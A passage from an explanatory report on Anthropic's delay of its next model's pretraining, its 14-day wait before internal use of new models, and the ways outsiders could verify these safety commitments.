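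Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also requires its most sensitive models to run on tightly restricted computers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These results support the case for delay because the company used the time to make a later response faster.

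Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, which fits Karnofsky's 2024 recommendation that companies try rough versions of a safety practice early and improve them. Karnofsky suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the problems they list. By that test, Anthropic's trial will be much more valuable if it leads to a longer wait within a few months.

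The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is also modest. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would shorten the next model's time horizon on any given date by about a fifth. The actual effect will probably be smaller, because Anthropic continued small-scale research.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't confirm even this much. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough. The company's prospectus had already mentioned postponing pretraining by more than a month, so the delay wasn't entirely new. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. An evaluator inside the company could check how staff use a new model during those two weeks. A hash filed with an auditor, as Wang proposes,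 would prove the model existed by the filing date, so the company couldn't pretend the wait had started earlier.
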